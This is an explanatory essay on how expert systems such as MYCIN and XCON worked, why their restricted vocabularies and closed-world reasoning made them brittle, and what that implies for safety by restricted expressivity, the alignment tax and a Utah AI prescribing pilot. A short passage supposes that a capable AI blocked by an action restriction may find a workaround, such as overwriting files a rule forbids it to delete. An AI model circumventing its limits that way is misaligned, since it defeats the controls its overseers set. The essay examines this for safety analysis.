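# What the brittleness of expert systems teaches about safety by restricted expressivity

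## How expert systems worked and what limiting expressivity means

An expert system is a computer program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules, to a narrow class of problems such as diagnosing an infection or identifying a molecule. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford began this line of work around 1965, and businesses widely adopted expert systems in the 1980s. Programmers wrote the rules by hand in a small formal language, so a doctor or an engineer could read a single rule and dispute it. The programs were often accurate within their subject but failed outside it, sometimes without any sign that they had failed.

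Expressivity is the range of things that a formal language, or a system built on it, can state, conclude or do. Restricting expressivity means deliberately limiting that range to gain a property such as predictability, readability or provable safety. Several current proposals for safe AI rely on such a limit. Expert systems, which have been in use for decades, are an earlier example of the benefits and drawbacks of this approach.

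### Rules and chaining

An expert system has two main parts. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules. The inference engine is the code that applies the rules to the facts to derive new facts. Because the two are separate, builders could change the facts and rules without changing the inference engine.

The house-wiring example in *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, part of an AI textbook, supplies three rules that are enough to show the mechanism:

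- R1: if the outside supply is live and the circuit breaker is sound, then wire w3 is live.
- R2: if w3 is live and switch s1 is up, then wire w1 is live.
- R3: if w1 is live and switch s2 is up, then wire w0, which feeds the lamp, is live.

Suppose the user enters four facts: the supply is live, the breaker is sound, and both switches are up. Forward chaining starts from these facts and derives what follows from them. The engine looks for a rule whose conditions all match, finds only R1, and adds "w3 is live" to the knowledge base. R2 can then fire, adding "w1 is live", and then R3 can fire, adding "w0 is live". No rule can add anything more, so the engine stops.

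Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether w0 is live, and works back to the facts. R3 concludes that w0 is live if w1 is live and s2 is up. The user has supplied the fact about s2, so the engine has to prove only that w1 is live. R2 derives that from "w3 is live", which R1 derives from the facts about the supply and the breaker. Both facts are on file, so the answer is yes. When a condition is neither on file nor derivable, the program can prompt the user for it, which is why many backward-chaining systems ran as a consultation.

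In both directions, the chain of rules also serves as an explanation. A user who wants to know why the program concluded that w0 is live can read R3, R2 and R1 and check each against the house. This is much of the reason rule-like designs appeal to people today.

### Treating the unprovable as false

Suppose nobody has mentioned switch s1. R2 then has no match, so the engine cannot derive that w0 is live. Under classical logic, the wire could still be either live or dead. A program that has to give useful answers often cannot leave the question open, and the usual practice was to answer no.

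Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gave the practice a formal statement under the name of the closed-world assumption. An atomic statement applies one predicate to named things, as in "a teaches B". Take a database DB, and for every atomic statement A that DB does not entail, add the negation of A:

closed DB = DB ∪ {¬A : A is atomic and DB does not entail A}

The answers to a question are then whatever follows from the enlarged database. Reiter pointed out that the programming languages PLANNER and Prolog relied on the same idea, since their "not" meant "not provable".

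His main example is a small school with four teachers, a, b, c and d, and three students, A, B and C. The database holds four facts: a teaches A, a teaches B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. The query is who does not teach B. Under the ordinary, open-world reading, the answer is the empty set, because the database contains no statement about whether c or d teaches B. Of the twelve possible pairs of teacher and student, eight are missing from the database, and the closed-world assumption adds a negation for each, including "c does not teach B" and "d does not teach B". The answer then becomes {c, d}, as people at the school would expect.

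Reiter used the closed-world assumption to avoid listing negative facts about a subject, which usually far outnumber the positive ones. Without it, an airline would have to list every flight it does not operate. He acknowledged that the assumption requires total knowledge of the subject. If the school did not know whether a teaches C, leaving the pair out would amount to denying that a teaches C.

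The same presumption applies to rules, where it is easier to miss. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains that if the only rules for a statement p are "p if q₁" up to "p if qₙ", the closed-world assumption turns them into "p if and only if q₁ or … or qₙ", which logicians call Clark's completion. The rules must therefore cover every way p can come about. R1 to R3 do not meet this requirement. The textbook's house has a pair of switches like those on a staircase, and a second wire carries current to w0 when both switches are down. A program given only R1 to R3 and the fact that both switches are down derives that w0 is dead, even though the lamp is lit. Each step of the derivation is valid, but two rules are missing, and the closed-world assumption turns that omission into a false conclusion.

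Closing the world, by counting whatever can't be proved as false, also allows a new fact to remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. In one of the textbook's examples, a travel agent's program infers that a resort is away from the beach because nobody has told it otherwise, and withdraws the inference when somebody does. This is convenient because users need only mention exceptions, but a property checked for one version of a knowledge base may no longer hold after a correct addition.

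### Why the language has to be small

The closed-world assumption can also make a database contradict itself, which is worse than a false denial. If a database contains only the statement "P(a) or P(b)", it entails neither P(a) nor P(b), so the assumption adds both "not P(a)" and "not P(b)". Together, these additions contradict the original statement. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the database is now useless.

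Statements of that form are ordinary. Another of Reiter's databases covers four people and two cities. It has a rule that everyone is in one city or the other, and it records where two of the people are. Open-world reasoning gives the correct answer that a third person, c, is in one of the two cities, without specifying which. Under the closed-world assumption, the same database yields the answer that c is in neither.

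Reiter's remedy was to restrict the database to Horn clauses. A clause is a list of atomic statements, any of which may be negated, joined by "or". The rule "if p and q, then r" is equivalent to the clause "not p, or not q, or r". A Horn clause is a clause with at most one statement that is not negated. R1, R2 and R3 are all Horn clauses, but "P(a) or P(b)" is not, because neither of its two statements is negated. Reiter proved that a consistent database made up only of Horn clauses stays consistent under the closed-world assumption.

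Adding the denials to a consistent database cannot create a contradiction, because the database and the denials are all true together in the situation where every atomic statement the database entails is true and every other atomic statement is false. Each if-then rule holds in that situation, because whenever the database entails all of a rule's conditions, it also entails the conclusion. A purely negative clause, such as "not both p and q", also holds, since otherwise the database would entail both p and q and would already have been inconsistent.

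Being Horn is sufficient for a database to stay consistent under closure, but not necessary. A database containing "P(a) or P(b)" and also P(a) is not Horn, yet it stays consistent, and Reiter said that he knew of no exact description of the databases that do. The Horn restriction guarantees consistency without case-by-case checking, because it excludes the kind of sentence that causes inconsistency.

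The restriction that rules out the contradiction also prevents the author from writing that a patient has one of two infections and that nobody yet knows which. A consistent program can also be wrong, as the staircase program is about the lamp. Small languages can make reasoning faster, which is a separate reason to use them.

### Missing facts and missing words

People often call a system "closed" without distinguishing the closed-world assumption from a closed vocabulary. A closed vocabulary is a fixed list of the things a system can represent, and the system cannot reason about anything that is not on the list.

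If the school hires a fifth teacher, e, and nobody adds e to the list of teachers, the closed-world assumption does not make "e teaches B" false, because the database cannot express any statement about e. A query for who does not teach B still returns {c, d}, whether or not e belongs in the answer. Going back to open-world reasoning would not help, because an open-world system can mark a statement as unknown only if it is about a teacher on the list, such as "c teaches B".

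The errors can also differ in direction. With plain rules like R1 to R3, the closed-world assumption can only add denials, while a gap in vocabulary can produce a false assertion. The three wiring rules contain no term for a cut cable, so if a nail cuts w0, the program still derives, under either assumption, that the wire is live.

Correcting a missing word also takes more steps than correcting a false denial, which only requires somebody to enter the missing fact. For a missing word, somebody has to notice that it is missing, add it, and then write or revise every rule it affects. For the nail in the wire, that means adding a condition to R3 and to any other rule about a wire that a nail might cut.

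John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, centred his criticism of expert systems on their vocabulary. In *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984), he used the word ontology for the set of entities over which a program's variables range, and described it as essentially what the program can have information about. He granted that expert systems often performed very impressively in their own fields, but he called them brittle because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations.

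A program that rejects an unfamiliar word is hard to extend, but the user can see that it has stopped. It is much more dangerous when the program recognizes every word but the problem involves something it has no word for, because the user may not see that anything is wrong. A designer can write rules to flag out-of-scope cases, but only the ones the designer foresees. The program can't flag the rest because it would have to describe its limits in terms of things outside its vocabulary.

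McCarthy had been arguing since 1958 that programs need common sense, so he was not a neutral observer of programs without it. But one can accept that a system is brittle in both of the senses he defined and still doubt that expressing common sense in formal rules is the way to fix it.

### Where a designer can put the limit

A limit on vocabulary is only one option. Designers can also restrict inference or action, and the three fail in different ways.

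MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on bacterial infections, had a restricted vocabulary and could reason only about the organisms on its list. Reiter's Horn databases restrict inference instead. Their vocabulary can be any size, but their clauses can't imply that one of two things is true without implying which one. MYCIN was also restricted in action, since it recommended antibiotics but left the physician to decide whether to prescribe them.

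A system with a restricted vocabulary cannot represent whatever its designer left out. A system with restricted inference may hold all the relevant facts and still not reach the conclusion they support. Restricting a system's actions does not restrict its reasoning, so it may still be able to represent a forbidden action. If it is capable enough and has a goal that the restriction obstructs, it may find a workaround, meaning a route outside the restricted language. Users also find workarounds when the permitted actions do not cover the job they have to do.

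The three also interact. A limit on action has to be written in some vocabulary, and it covers only what that vocabulary can describe. For example, a rule that forbids an agent to delete files does not stop it from overwriting them with blanks.

### The alignment tax

Whether anyone adopts such a limit depends a good deal on its alignment tax. AI researchers use this term for the extra cost or lost performance of a safer AI system compared with the best less safe alternative.

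The earliest quotation in Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* comes from a talk that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", and credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term could be older than that quotation, but *Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a blog post about the concept, also credits the idea to Yudkowsky and says Christiano made the term popular.

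Yudkowsky had described the same idea in 2017 in *Aligning adds time*, without using the word "tax". He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power: a responsible one, careful enough to have a better than one-in-four chance of success, and one that cuts every corner. He argued that the responsible project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. His evidence was a set of analogies, including space probes, which nobody can repair after launch, and the OpenBSD operating system, whose developers kept its code more minimal than that of larger projects for security. His figures are estimates drawn from other branches of engineering, and nobody has measured the extra time directly. Several of the likely delays he listed are restrictions in the sense used here. Where programmers needed to understand what a component does, they could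 not use a very large neural network. Humans would have to approve every "major" event, which would limit the whole system to their pace.

Machine-learning researchers took up the term soon afterwards and narrowed it. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the effect, in 2021. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) gives a typical definition: a model's score on a general set of tests before safety training, minus its score afterwards. This measure is sensible when a developer adds safety to a finished model. It does not work for a system that is restricted by design, because there is no earlier, unrestricted version to compare it with. Such a system can only be compared with whatever else a customer could have used, so the broader definition fits.

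*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, divides the broader burden into three parts: lost performance, the expense of development, and delay before deployment. Hand-written rules bring all three, and they also have to be updated as the world changes. This upkeep fits Leike's scheme awkwardly. In his examples the work gets cheaper with repetition because a team can reuse its data and code for the next model, whereas rules about last year's drugs or products don't help with this year's.

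The tax can also be zero or negative. The blog post on its history cites experiments at Anthropic in which training with human feedback made small models worse on standard tests and larger ones better. It also includes the sceptical view that such training adds too little safety for the word "tax" to mean much. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

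Christiano's online overview of the field, *AI alignment landscape*, includes two ways to deal with a tax. Technical work can lower it, and strategy and policy can make developers more able and willing to bear it.

A straightforward way to lower it is to fit safety work into what developers already do. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that its method does this, since it adds synthetic text to the existing training data and needs no new algorithm. In his 2019 talk, Christiano mentioned the more ambitious option of advancing whichever kind of AI is easiest to align, such as systems that draw inferences from beliefs people can read. Expert systems roughly fit that description.

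Getting developers to accept a loss of capability for the sake of safety is harder. Leike argues that companies in a competitive market cannot accept a large loss unless somebody enforces the same standard on all of them, because customers who care about the lost capability will go elsewhere. He points to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the case shows only a correlation. He adds that the pressure is weaker for an AI system that does alignment research inside a laboratory, where there are no customers to lose and even a very large loss of performance might be tolerable.

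The builders of expert systems seldom had safety in mind when they limited what a system could say or do. MYCIN's designers had users type single words and stock phrases, and McCarthy's explanation is that this spared the program from having to understand free English. Reiter adopted the closed-world assumption because nobody could list all the negative facts. They wanted programs that they could build and depend on, and with the methods of the time, a small language was the way to get them.

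A tax is measured against a less restricted alternative, and for much of the 1970s no such alternative worked well enough to tempt buyers away from expert systems. The restriction was then part of what made them useful. It became a competitive disadvantage only when something less restricted could do the same job. The history of expert systems is therefore good evidence about brittleness and upkeep, which come with a small language whatever the motive for choosing it. It is much weaker evidence about whether a small language can constrain a capable system that has reasons to get around it, because no expert system tested that.

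## MYCIN: expert advice inside a fixed vocabulary

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on antibiotics for bacterial infections of the blood and, later, for meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. In severe cases, physicians must choose drugs within the first day or two, often before the laboratory has identified the organism. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the builders' book about MYCIN, the knowledge base grew to 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts in tables. In a blinded test on difficult cases, MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but the team never tried it on a hospital ward.

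### A consultation

A consultation was a typed interview. The program's goal was to find which organisms needed treatment, and it chained backward from that goal, through each organism's identity, to questions for the physician. In one recorded consultation, the program asked in its sixteenth question whether the patient had recently had persistent headaches or other neurological symptoms, and in its seventeenth whether a physician had observed signs such as a stiff neck or seizures. The user answered yes to both, and the program reported that it would regard the cultures of the patient's spinal fluid as associated with meningitis.

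A typical rule, put into plain English, reads:

> If the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, then there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

Gram-negative bacteria lose the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain, and anaerobic bacteria grow without oxygen. If the physician has already entered the stain result and the shape, only the third condition is unknown, so the next question is whether the organism grows without oxygen.

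Plain backward chaining could produce silly questions. If a rule's last condition concerned pregnancy, the engine would work through all the earlier conditions before rejecting the rule because the patient was a man. The builders fixed this by adding a check for conditions already known to be false and a few rules that ran forward as soon as the user typed an answer. One such rule concluded from "male" that the patient was not pregnant.

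### Certainty factors

The 0.6 in the rule is a certainty factor. The builders asked their medical experts how much more strongly they believed the conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. For evidence in favour of a hypothesis h, the answer roughly corresponds to

(P(h given the evidence) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

which is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Evidence that raises a probability from 0.2 to 0.68 removes 0.48 of the 0.8 that was left, so its certainty factor is 0.6.

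Now suppose a second rule also applies. It concludes *Bacteroides* with a factor of 0.7 when the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the organism probably entered through the gut. MYCIN combined two positive factors as follows:

CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1) = 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88

The second rule removes 70% of the doubt that the first one left. The order of the rules does not affect the total, which can never exceed 1. When a condition was uncertain, the engine multiplied the rule's factor by the certainty of its weakest condition. If the laboratory's finding that the organism is anaerobic has a certainty of 0.8, the first rule contributes 0.48.

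This arithmetic partly made up for the inability of Horn clauses to express "either this infection or that one". MYCIN could consider several organisms at once, each with its own certainty factor, and recommend drugs to cover all the likely or especially dangerous ones.

The formula also treats every rule as independent evidence, even when two rules rest on findings that are often related, such as a high fever and a high white-cell count. Twenty-one rules at 0.2 each would raise the certainty factor for any organism to 0.99. The builders had to correct for overlap by hand, either combining related findings into one rule or lowering the factors.

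MYCIN's builders also added a cut-off of 0.2, below which the program dropped a line of inquiry, to spare the user needless questions. They admitted that the value was arbitrary. Two rules that each support *Streptococcus* at 0.1 combine to give 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the program drops the organism from its list of possible causes. The builders then sometimes chose a rule's factor with the cut-off in mind, so the factor no longer recorded only what an expert believed.

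MYCIN's builders eventually gave up trying to justify certainty factors by probability theory. They thought the factors were more accurately read as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion, since a factor for *Streptococcus* combined the likelihood of the infection with the danger of leaving it untreated. They found the numbers good enough to sort organisms into strong, middling and weak candidates, but not to rank organisms within a group.

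### What the explanations explained

While a question was on the screen, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that would use the answer. For the question about oxygen, that would be the *Bacteroides* rule, with the stain and shape already established. A second WHY moved one step up the chain, to the rule that would use the organism's identity. HOW went back down the chain, showing which rules the program had used to conclude a fact, or that somebody had typed it in.

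These answers took little extra work to produce, because the engine only had to search its record of the rules it had used. "Why not" questions about an organism that MYCIN had never considered required additional mechanisms, since the record did not include rules the engine had not tried.

However, an explanation was only as good as the rule it displayed. The builders pointed out that their format did not separate a causal fact (streptomycin can cause deafness) from a chance pattern (at their institution, proportionally more left-handed people had caught *E. coli*). A physician who wanted the medical theory behind a rule could not get it from the program. When the team built a tutoring program, GUIDON, on the same knowledge base, they found that the rules sufficient for expert performance did not work well enough for teaching, because students could not see how they fitted together.

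The builders declined to publish the rules as a reference for physicians, saying they were "not readable as text". This weakens one of the main attractions of rule-like designs, which is that people can inspect the rules. A specialist could check and dispute a single MYCIN rule, but no one could have learned how the program diagnosed an infection by reading all 450, because part of the strategy was in how the engine used them.

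### The blinded evaluation

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), which first appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, compared MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis with those of physicians. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten diagnostically difficult cases from the records of a county hospital, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. A written summary described each case up to the start of treatment.

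Five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same case summaries that the team used to run MYCIN. They could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. With MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, each case had ten prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions who had published on meningitis then judged the 100 prescriptions. They did not know who had written each one, or that one prescriber was a computer program. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable, and the first two ratings counted as acceptable.

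| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases a majority accepted (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
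| Faculty 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty averaged 55.5%. Ratings differed significantly among the ten prescribers (p < 0.01), but MYCIN led the best-rated faculty member by two ratings out of 80, too few to rank one above the other. The figures support only the claim that MYCIN prescribed as well as Stanford's specialists on these cases.

MYCIN was also sparing with drugs. The physicians who treated the patients gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN's three losses came from the same restraint, as each time it prescribed penicillin alone when at least half of the evaluators wanted two drugs.

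Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation, but the choice of cases matters more for the question of brittleness. All ten patients had infectious meningitis, so a physician had already established that each case belonged to MYCIN's subject. People had also summarized what happened at the bedside so that a user could answer the program's questions from the summary. The study is good evidence that MYCIN was accurate inside its vocabulary, but it could not show how the program behaved outside it.

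### What the vocabulary left out

MYCIN looked for causes of infection on a fixed list of 120 organisms. Rules linked evidence directly to only 25 of these, and the program handled the rest through tables or the results of earlier cultures. According to McCarthy, MYCIN could have information about things such as bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It stored facts about the patient under discussion but could not compare patients, and McCarthy thought this would make it hard to modify the program to learn from its own cases.

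The builders chose this narrowness on purpose. One of their criteria for a suitable problem was that it fit a "closed world", meaning that a reasonably small vocabulary could cover it. (This is different from Reiter's closed-world assumption.) They gave the small vocabulary of infectious-disease therapy as one reason MYCIN worked so well.

McCarthy's best-known example shows how this narrowness could endanger a patient. If a user tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in the intestines, the program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, McCarthy explains that while the antibiotic is working, damage to the intestines causes a loss of fluid that is likely to be fatal.

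MYCIN failed here to recognise its own limits, which is one half of brittleness. Its vocabulary covered the organism, the site and a drug that works against the infection, so nothing in the consultation indicated a problem. Somebody could have fixed this case by adding a rule that recommends fluids for cholera. But MYCIN's rules went straight from findings to treatment, without predicting what would happen to the patient. To detect the problem in general, it would have needed to represent two processes running at once, one of which kills the patient before the other cures the infection. McCarthy considered finding a convenient formalism for such concurrent events a major unsolved problem of AI.

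The builders tended to patch the system by adding rules. They wrote that they were always tempted to do this before changing the framework, and would therefore be slow to correct fundamental limitations.

McCarthy's point about *Legionella* illustrates the other half of brittleness, which is that such programs are hard to extend. Researchers came to understand this bacterium, the cause of Legionnaires' disease, only after the team had finished MYCIN. A physician who typed the name got the reply "unrecognized response". Extending the program would have meant adding the organism, its properties and its sensitivity to each drug, then writing rules that linked it to symptoms and tests.

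Only a physician who already suspected *Legionella* would have seen that reply. For any other physician, MYCIN would have continued evaluating the evidence for the organisms on its list, and the consultation would have looked ordinary. Whether a user notices that a word is missing can therefore depend on what the user already knows.

A third mistake had a simpler cause, a single missing rule. McCarthy, testing the program with mischievous input, told it that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and MYCIN accepted this. It had terms for both facts and even a rule that men are not pregnant. The builders reported that users without medical training, including one of the book's authors, had found similar bugs through ignorance, and that they knew of no safeguard against it.

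### Why no ward used it

The builders had intended from the start to test MYCIN on hospital wards, but in 1978 they retired the infectious-disease knowledge base without doing so. Funding and staffing explain much of the timing. The National Institutes of Health paid for the first three years. After that, agencies with clinical interests wanted finished programs they could send to hospitals. Other agencies accepted that research was still needed, but the team could not persuade them to fund medicine and AI together, and only the AI work received further funding. By 1977 the medical collaborators were moving on for other reasons.

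The program also ran only in Interlisp, a programming language that needed the kind of computer found in research laboratories. To run it on smaller machines, the team would have had to rewrite a large system, which they didn't want to do.

Even with money and suitable machines, MYCIN would have fitted badly into a physician's day. A consultation required about 50 or 60 typed answers, and few physicians wanted to type at all. Some of the answers were already on other computers in the same building. The builders concluded that the interview format raised the burden of getting advice "beyond acceptable limits", and that clinicians would rather phone a specialist.

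The restricted language was part of what made MYCIN slow to use. The program could process only short replies to its own questions, so a physician who knew the decisive fact had to wait until MYCIN asked for it. The team tried to let users describe a patient in free text, but the program missed many of the facts. MYCIN also asked more questions as its knowledge base grew, so adding rules to make it less brittle would have made it slower to use.

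Yu and colleagues reported that frequent additions kept MYCIN up to date, and that in one case it used a drug recommendation that physicians could find only in recent issues of specialist journals. When the project ended and the additions stopped, the rules began to go out of date. McCarthy later asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassettes to doctors with microcomputers, and some said yes, provided there was a way to keep its database current. Outdated knowledge was therefore more an obstacle to reviving MYCIN than a reason for retiring it. Maintaining the rules was a bigger problem for XCON, a commercial system that its owner depended on every day.

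Liability is harder to assess, because MYCIN never gave advice on a live ward where a patient could have sued over it. Its builders discuss liability mainly as a reason for the program to explain its advice. A physician who prescribes a drug without understanding the alternatives may be legally negligent, so even accurate advice would have been of little use if the program could not justify it.

The builders also saw professional pride as an obstacle. The interview treated the program as the expert and put the physician in the position of asking a machine for help, which they found "difficult to sell" in medicine. They had documented that physicians often chose antibiotics badly, and had assumed that a program which did better would spread by itself, an assumption they later called naive. Physicians at their own teaching hospital either didn't need or didn't want the help.

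Workflow is the best supported of these four obstacles, because the team changed it and saw a difference. ONCOCIN, a successor for cancer treatment, let physicians enter data on a flow sheet through a special keypad. The team also tried a version in which physicians stated their own plan and the program interrupted only if that plan was significantly worse than the one the program would have recommended. The builders reported that physicians could be motivated to use such an aid in a carefully chosen setting. ONCOCIN was still a rule-based system with a narrow subject, which suggests that physicians could accept a small vocabulary if using it took little time.

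MYCIN's retirement is therefore only weak evidence that a fixed vocabulary makes a program unusable. The vocabulary contributed to the retirement by making interviews long and coverage narrow, and the builders listed the narrow coverage among the reasons MYCIN would not be cost-effective.

### Relying on the physician

McCarthy gave the standard reply to his own cholera example when he wrote that MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense if the user has common sense and understands the program's limitations. A physician will presumably know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and will look elsewhere for how to treat it.

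This reply is convincing for cholera, since almost any physician would notice the omission. It is less convincing near the edge of MYCIN's own subject. Yu and colleagues thought the program would be most valuable to practising physicians with limited experience of particular infections. Those physicians could catch a mistake about general medicine, but they would struggle to notice an outdated dose or a missing organism, because they were consulting MYCIN for that knowledge. The reply also assumes that a physician reads the advice before anyone acts on it.

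In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that gradually removes that assumption. It allows Nolla Health, a start-up, to use an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports a starting price of $4.99 a month and three stages of physician review, which *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes in detail. In the first stage, a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day. In the third, physicians check a sample once a week. The pilot is limited to adults and to creams and other topical treatments, and it excludes severe acne.

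The limit here is on the system's actions. Nolla says that the system can select only from approved treatment pathways, using facial photographs and structured clinical data. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that the system analyses the photographs, maps the patient's skin and generates a recommendation. Neither account describes the model that does this. Interpreting photographs of faces almost certainly takes a model trained on examples, which would be far less restricted than MYCIN's rules and would not give physicians a chain of rules to inspect.

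Open input removes much of MYCIN's workflow problem, because a patient uploads photographs and some basic health information instead of typing 60 answers. The closed list of treatments limits the harm a mistake can do, since the system cannot put a patient on a dangerous oral drug. Looser review in the later stages is therefore easier to defend than it would be for meningitis, where a wrong choice can kill within days.

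But the list restricts only what the system can prescribe, so it can't prevent a wrong diagnosis. If the system mistakes another skin condition for acne, every drug it can prescribe will be wrong for the patient, even though all of them are permitted. MYCIN's cholera advice had a similar problem. Tetracycline was a legitimate drug, but the advice was dangerous because of what the program left out. Nolla has ways to catch such cases. Patients check in weekly, and KSL reports that they move to a human clinician if they don't get the results they want or if they need anything other than a topical drug. In the first stage, a physician can also spot the error before the patient gets the drug. By the third stage, most prescriptions will go out without any physician looking at them, and a missed diagnosis may be discovered only when the treatment fails.

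In an earlier Utah pilot, the company Doctronic may renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs, but only for patients to whom a licensed clinician has already prescribed them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Its list is much longer than Nolla's, but a person has made the original diagnosis.

The public evidence on Nolla's accuracy is thinner than it was for MYCIN. The company says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. That figure is not comparable with MYCIN's 65%, which came from hard cases where the experts disagreed. It is also unclear from the published reports whether the clinicians judged Nolla's recommendations blind.

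Utah has settled a question about liability that MYCIN's builders left open. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming, in its terms of service, legal liability for physical or medical harm from its system's outputs. It also limits Nolla to the services in its approved proposal, which the parties can amend in writing. The agreement cannot waive federal law, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needed federal review before the pilot started.

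## XCON: the cost of writing rules and keeping them true

MYCIN's rules could go out of date without harming anyone, because no hospital relied on them. But from January 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer manufacturer, relied on an expert system in daily production to work out how to assemble the computers its customers ordered. The program's author called it R1, and Digital called it XCON. The first usable version took less than a person-year to write, but Digital needed a permanent team to keep it correct.

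### Configuring a VAX

Digital let customers choose the parts of a computer individually, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. An order might contain parts that did not work together, or lack a part that the others needed. Employees called technical editors checked each order and drew up instructions for the technicians who built the machine. The checking held up production. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an insider's account of AI at Digital, reports that many attempts to automate it had failed.

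John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, began work on the problem in December 1978, starting with one model, the VAX-11/780. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) counted about 420 parts that a customer could order for it. Each had about eight properties that mattered, such as its voltage or the number of devices it could control. His program, R1, stored these roughly 3,300 facts in a database and the constraints on how parts fit together in rules. By the spring of 1980 it had 772 rules. Of these, 480 were about configuration, and the rest were for tasks such as counting parts and printing diagrams.

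R1 chained forward from the order, applying one rule at a time. Only rules for the current subtask, such as filling a cabinet, could fire. If two rules matched and one had all of the other's conditions plus more, the engine applied the more specific rule, on the assumption that somebody had written it for that special case.

In December 1979 R1 processed an order with 19 lines, one of which was a packaged system with many parts. R1 first expanded the bundles into their parts, which gave it 142 parts to configure. It then checked that they all ran on the same voltage and frequency, and that there were enough controllers for the devices. The order included ten disk drives of one type, eight requested separately and two in the packaged system, but only one controller for them, which could run eight. R1 connected eight drives, left out the other two, and noted that the customer might have forgotten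 a second controller.

About 240 steps into the run, R1 was filling the main cabinet. It put in a unibus adaptor, which connects the processor to a group of other devices, and opened the subtask of assigning a power supply. Three of the rules for that subtask, in simplified form, are:

- P2: if a module is in the cabinet and a power supply is available, put the supply in the space reserved for it.
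- P6: if the module is a unibus adaptor and a supply is available, but no H7101 regulator is, add that regulator to the order.
- P7: if the module is a unibus adaptor and both a supply and an H7101 regulator are available, put both in the cabinet.

If there is no spare regulator, P6 fires and adds one, which satisfies P7's conditions. P7 then fires ahead of P2, even though P2 also matches. After about 1,250 steps, R1 started printing its diagrams. By then it had added five parts to the order, including an H7101 regulator.

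R1 almost never had to undo a step. Its subtasks were ordered so that everything a decision depended on was already settled, and each choice affected only the parts of the machine R1 had not yet configured. The exception was arranging modules along the unibus, where the best sequence might not fit the space and power limits. In a sample of 20 orders, R1 arranged the modules on the first attempt for 18 and needed three attempts for the other two. Human configurers backtracked more often.

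This efficiency depended on a narrow, well-structured task, and R1's vocabulary did not cover all of it. R1 could not represent the customer's room, so it laid out every machine in a straight line. For the December order, it assigned three 15-foot cables to a distance it estimated at 25 feet. Unlike the mistake in MYCIN's advice on cholera, this one was easy to see because R1 printed both lengths.

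### Getting knowledge out of experts

The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck is the slow and costly work of getting experts' knowledge into formal rules. Feigenbaum, whose Stanford group had started the field, described it as the main obstacle to building expert systems. He held that a program's performance depended mostly on how much it knew, and programmers usually got that knowledge through long interviews with specialists.

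McDermott's interviews started well. He spent five or six days learning the basics, read two manuals, and wrote a prototype that could configure simple orders. The experts could easily describe the subtasks and their order. But within a subtask, their knowledge took the form "do y, unless z", and they were bad at listing the exceptions. When McDermott pressed them for anything he had missed, they typically assured him that he had everything.

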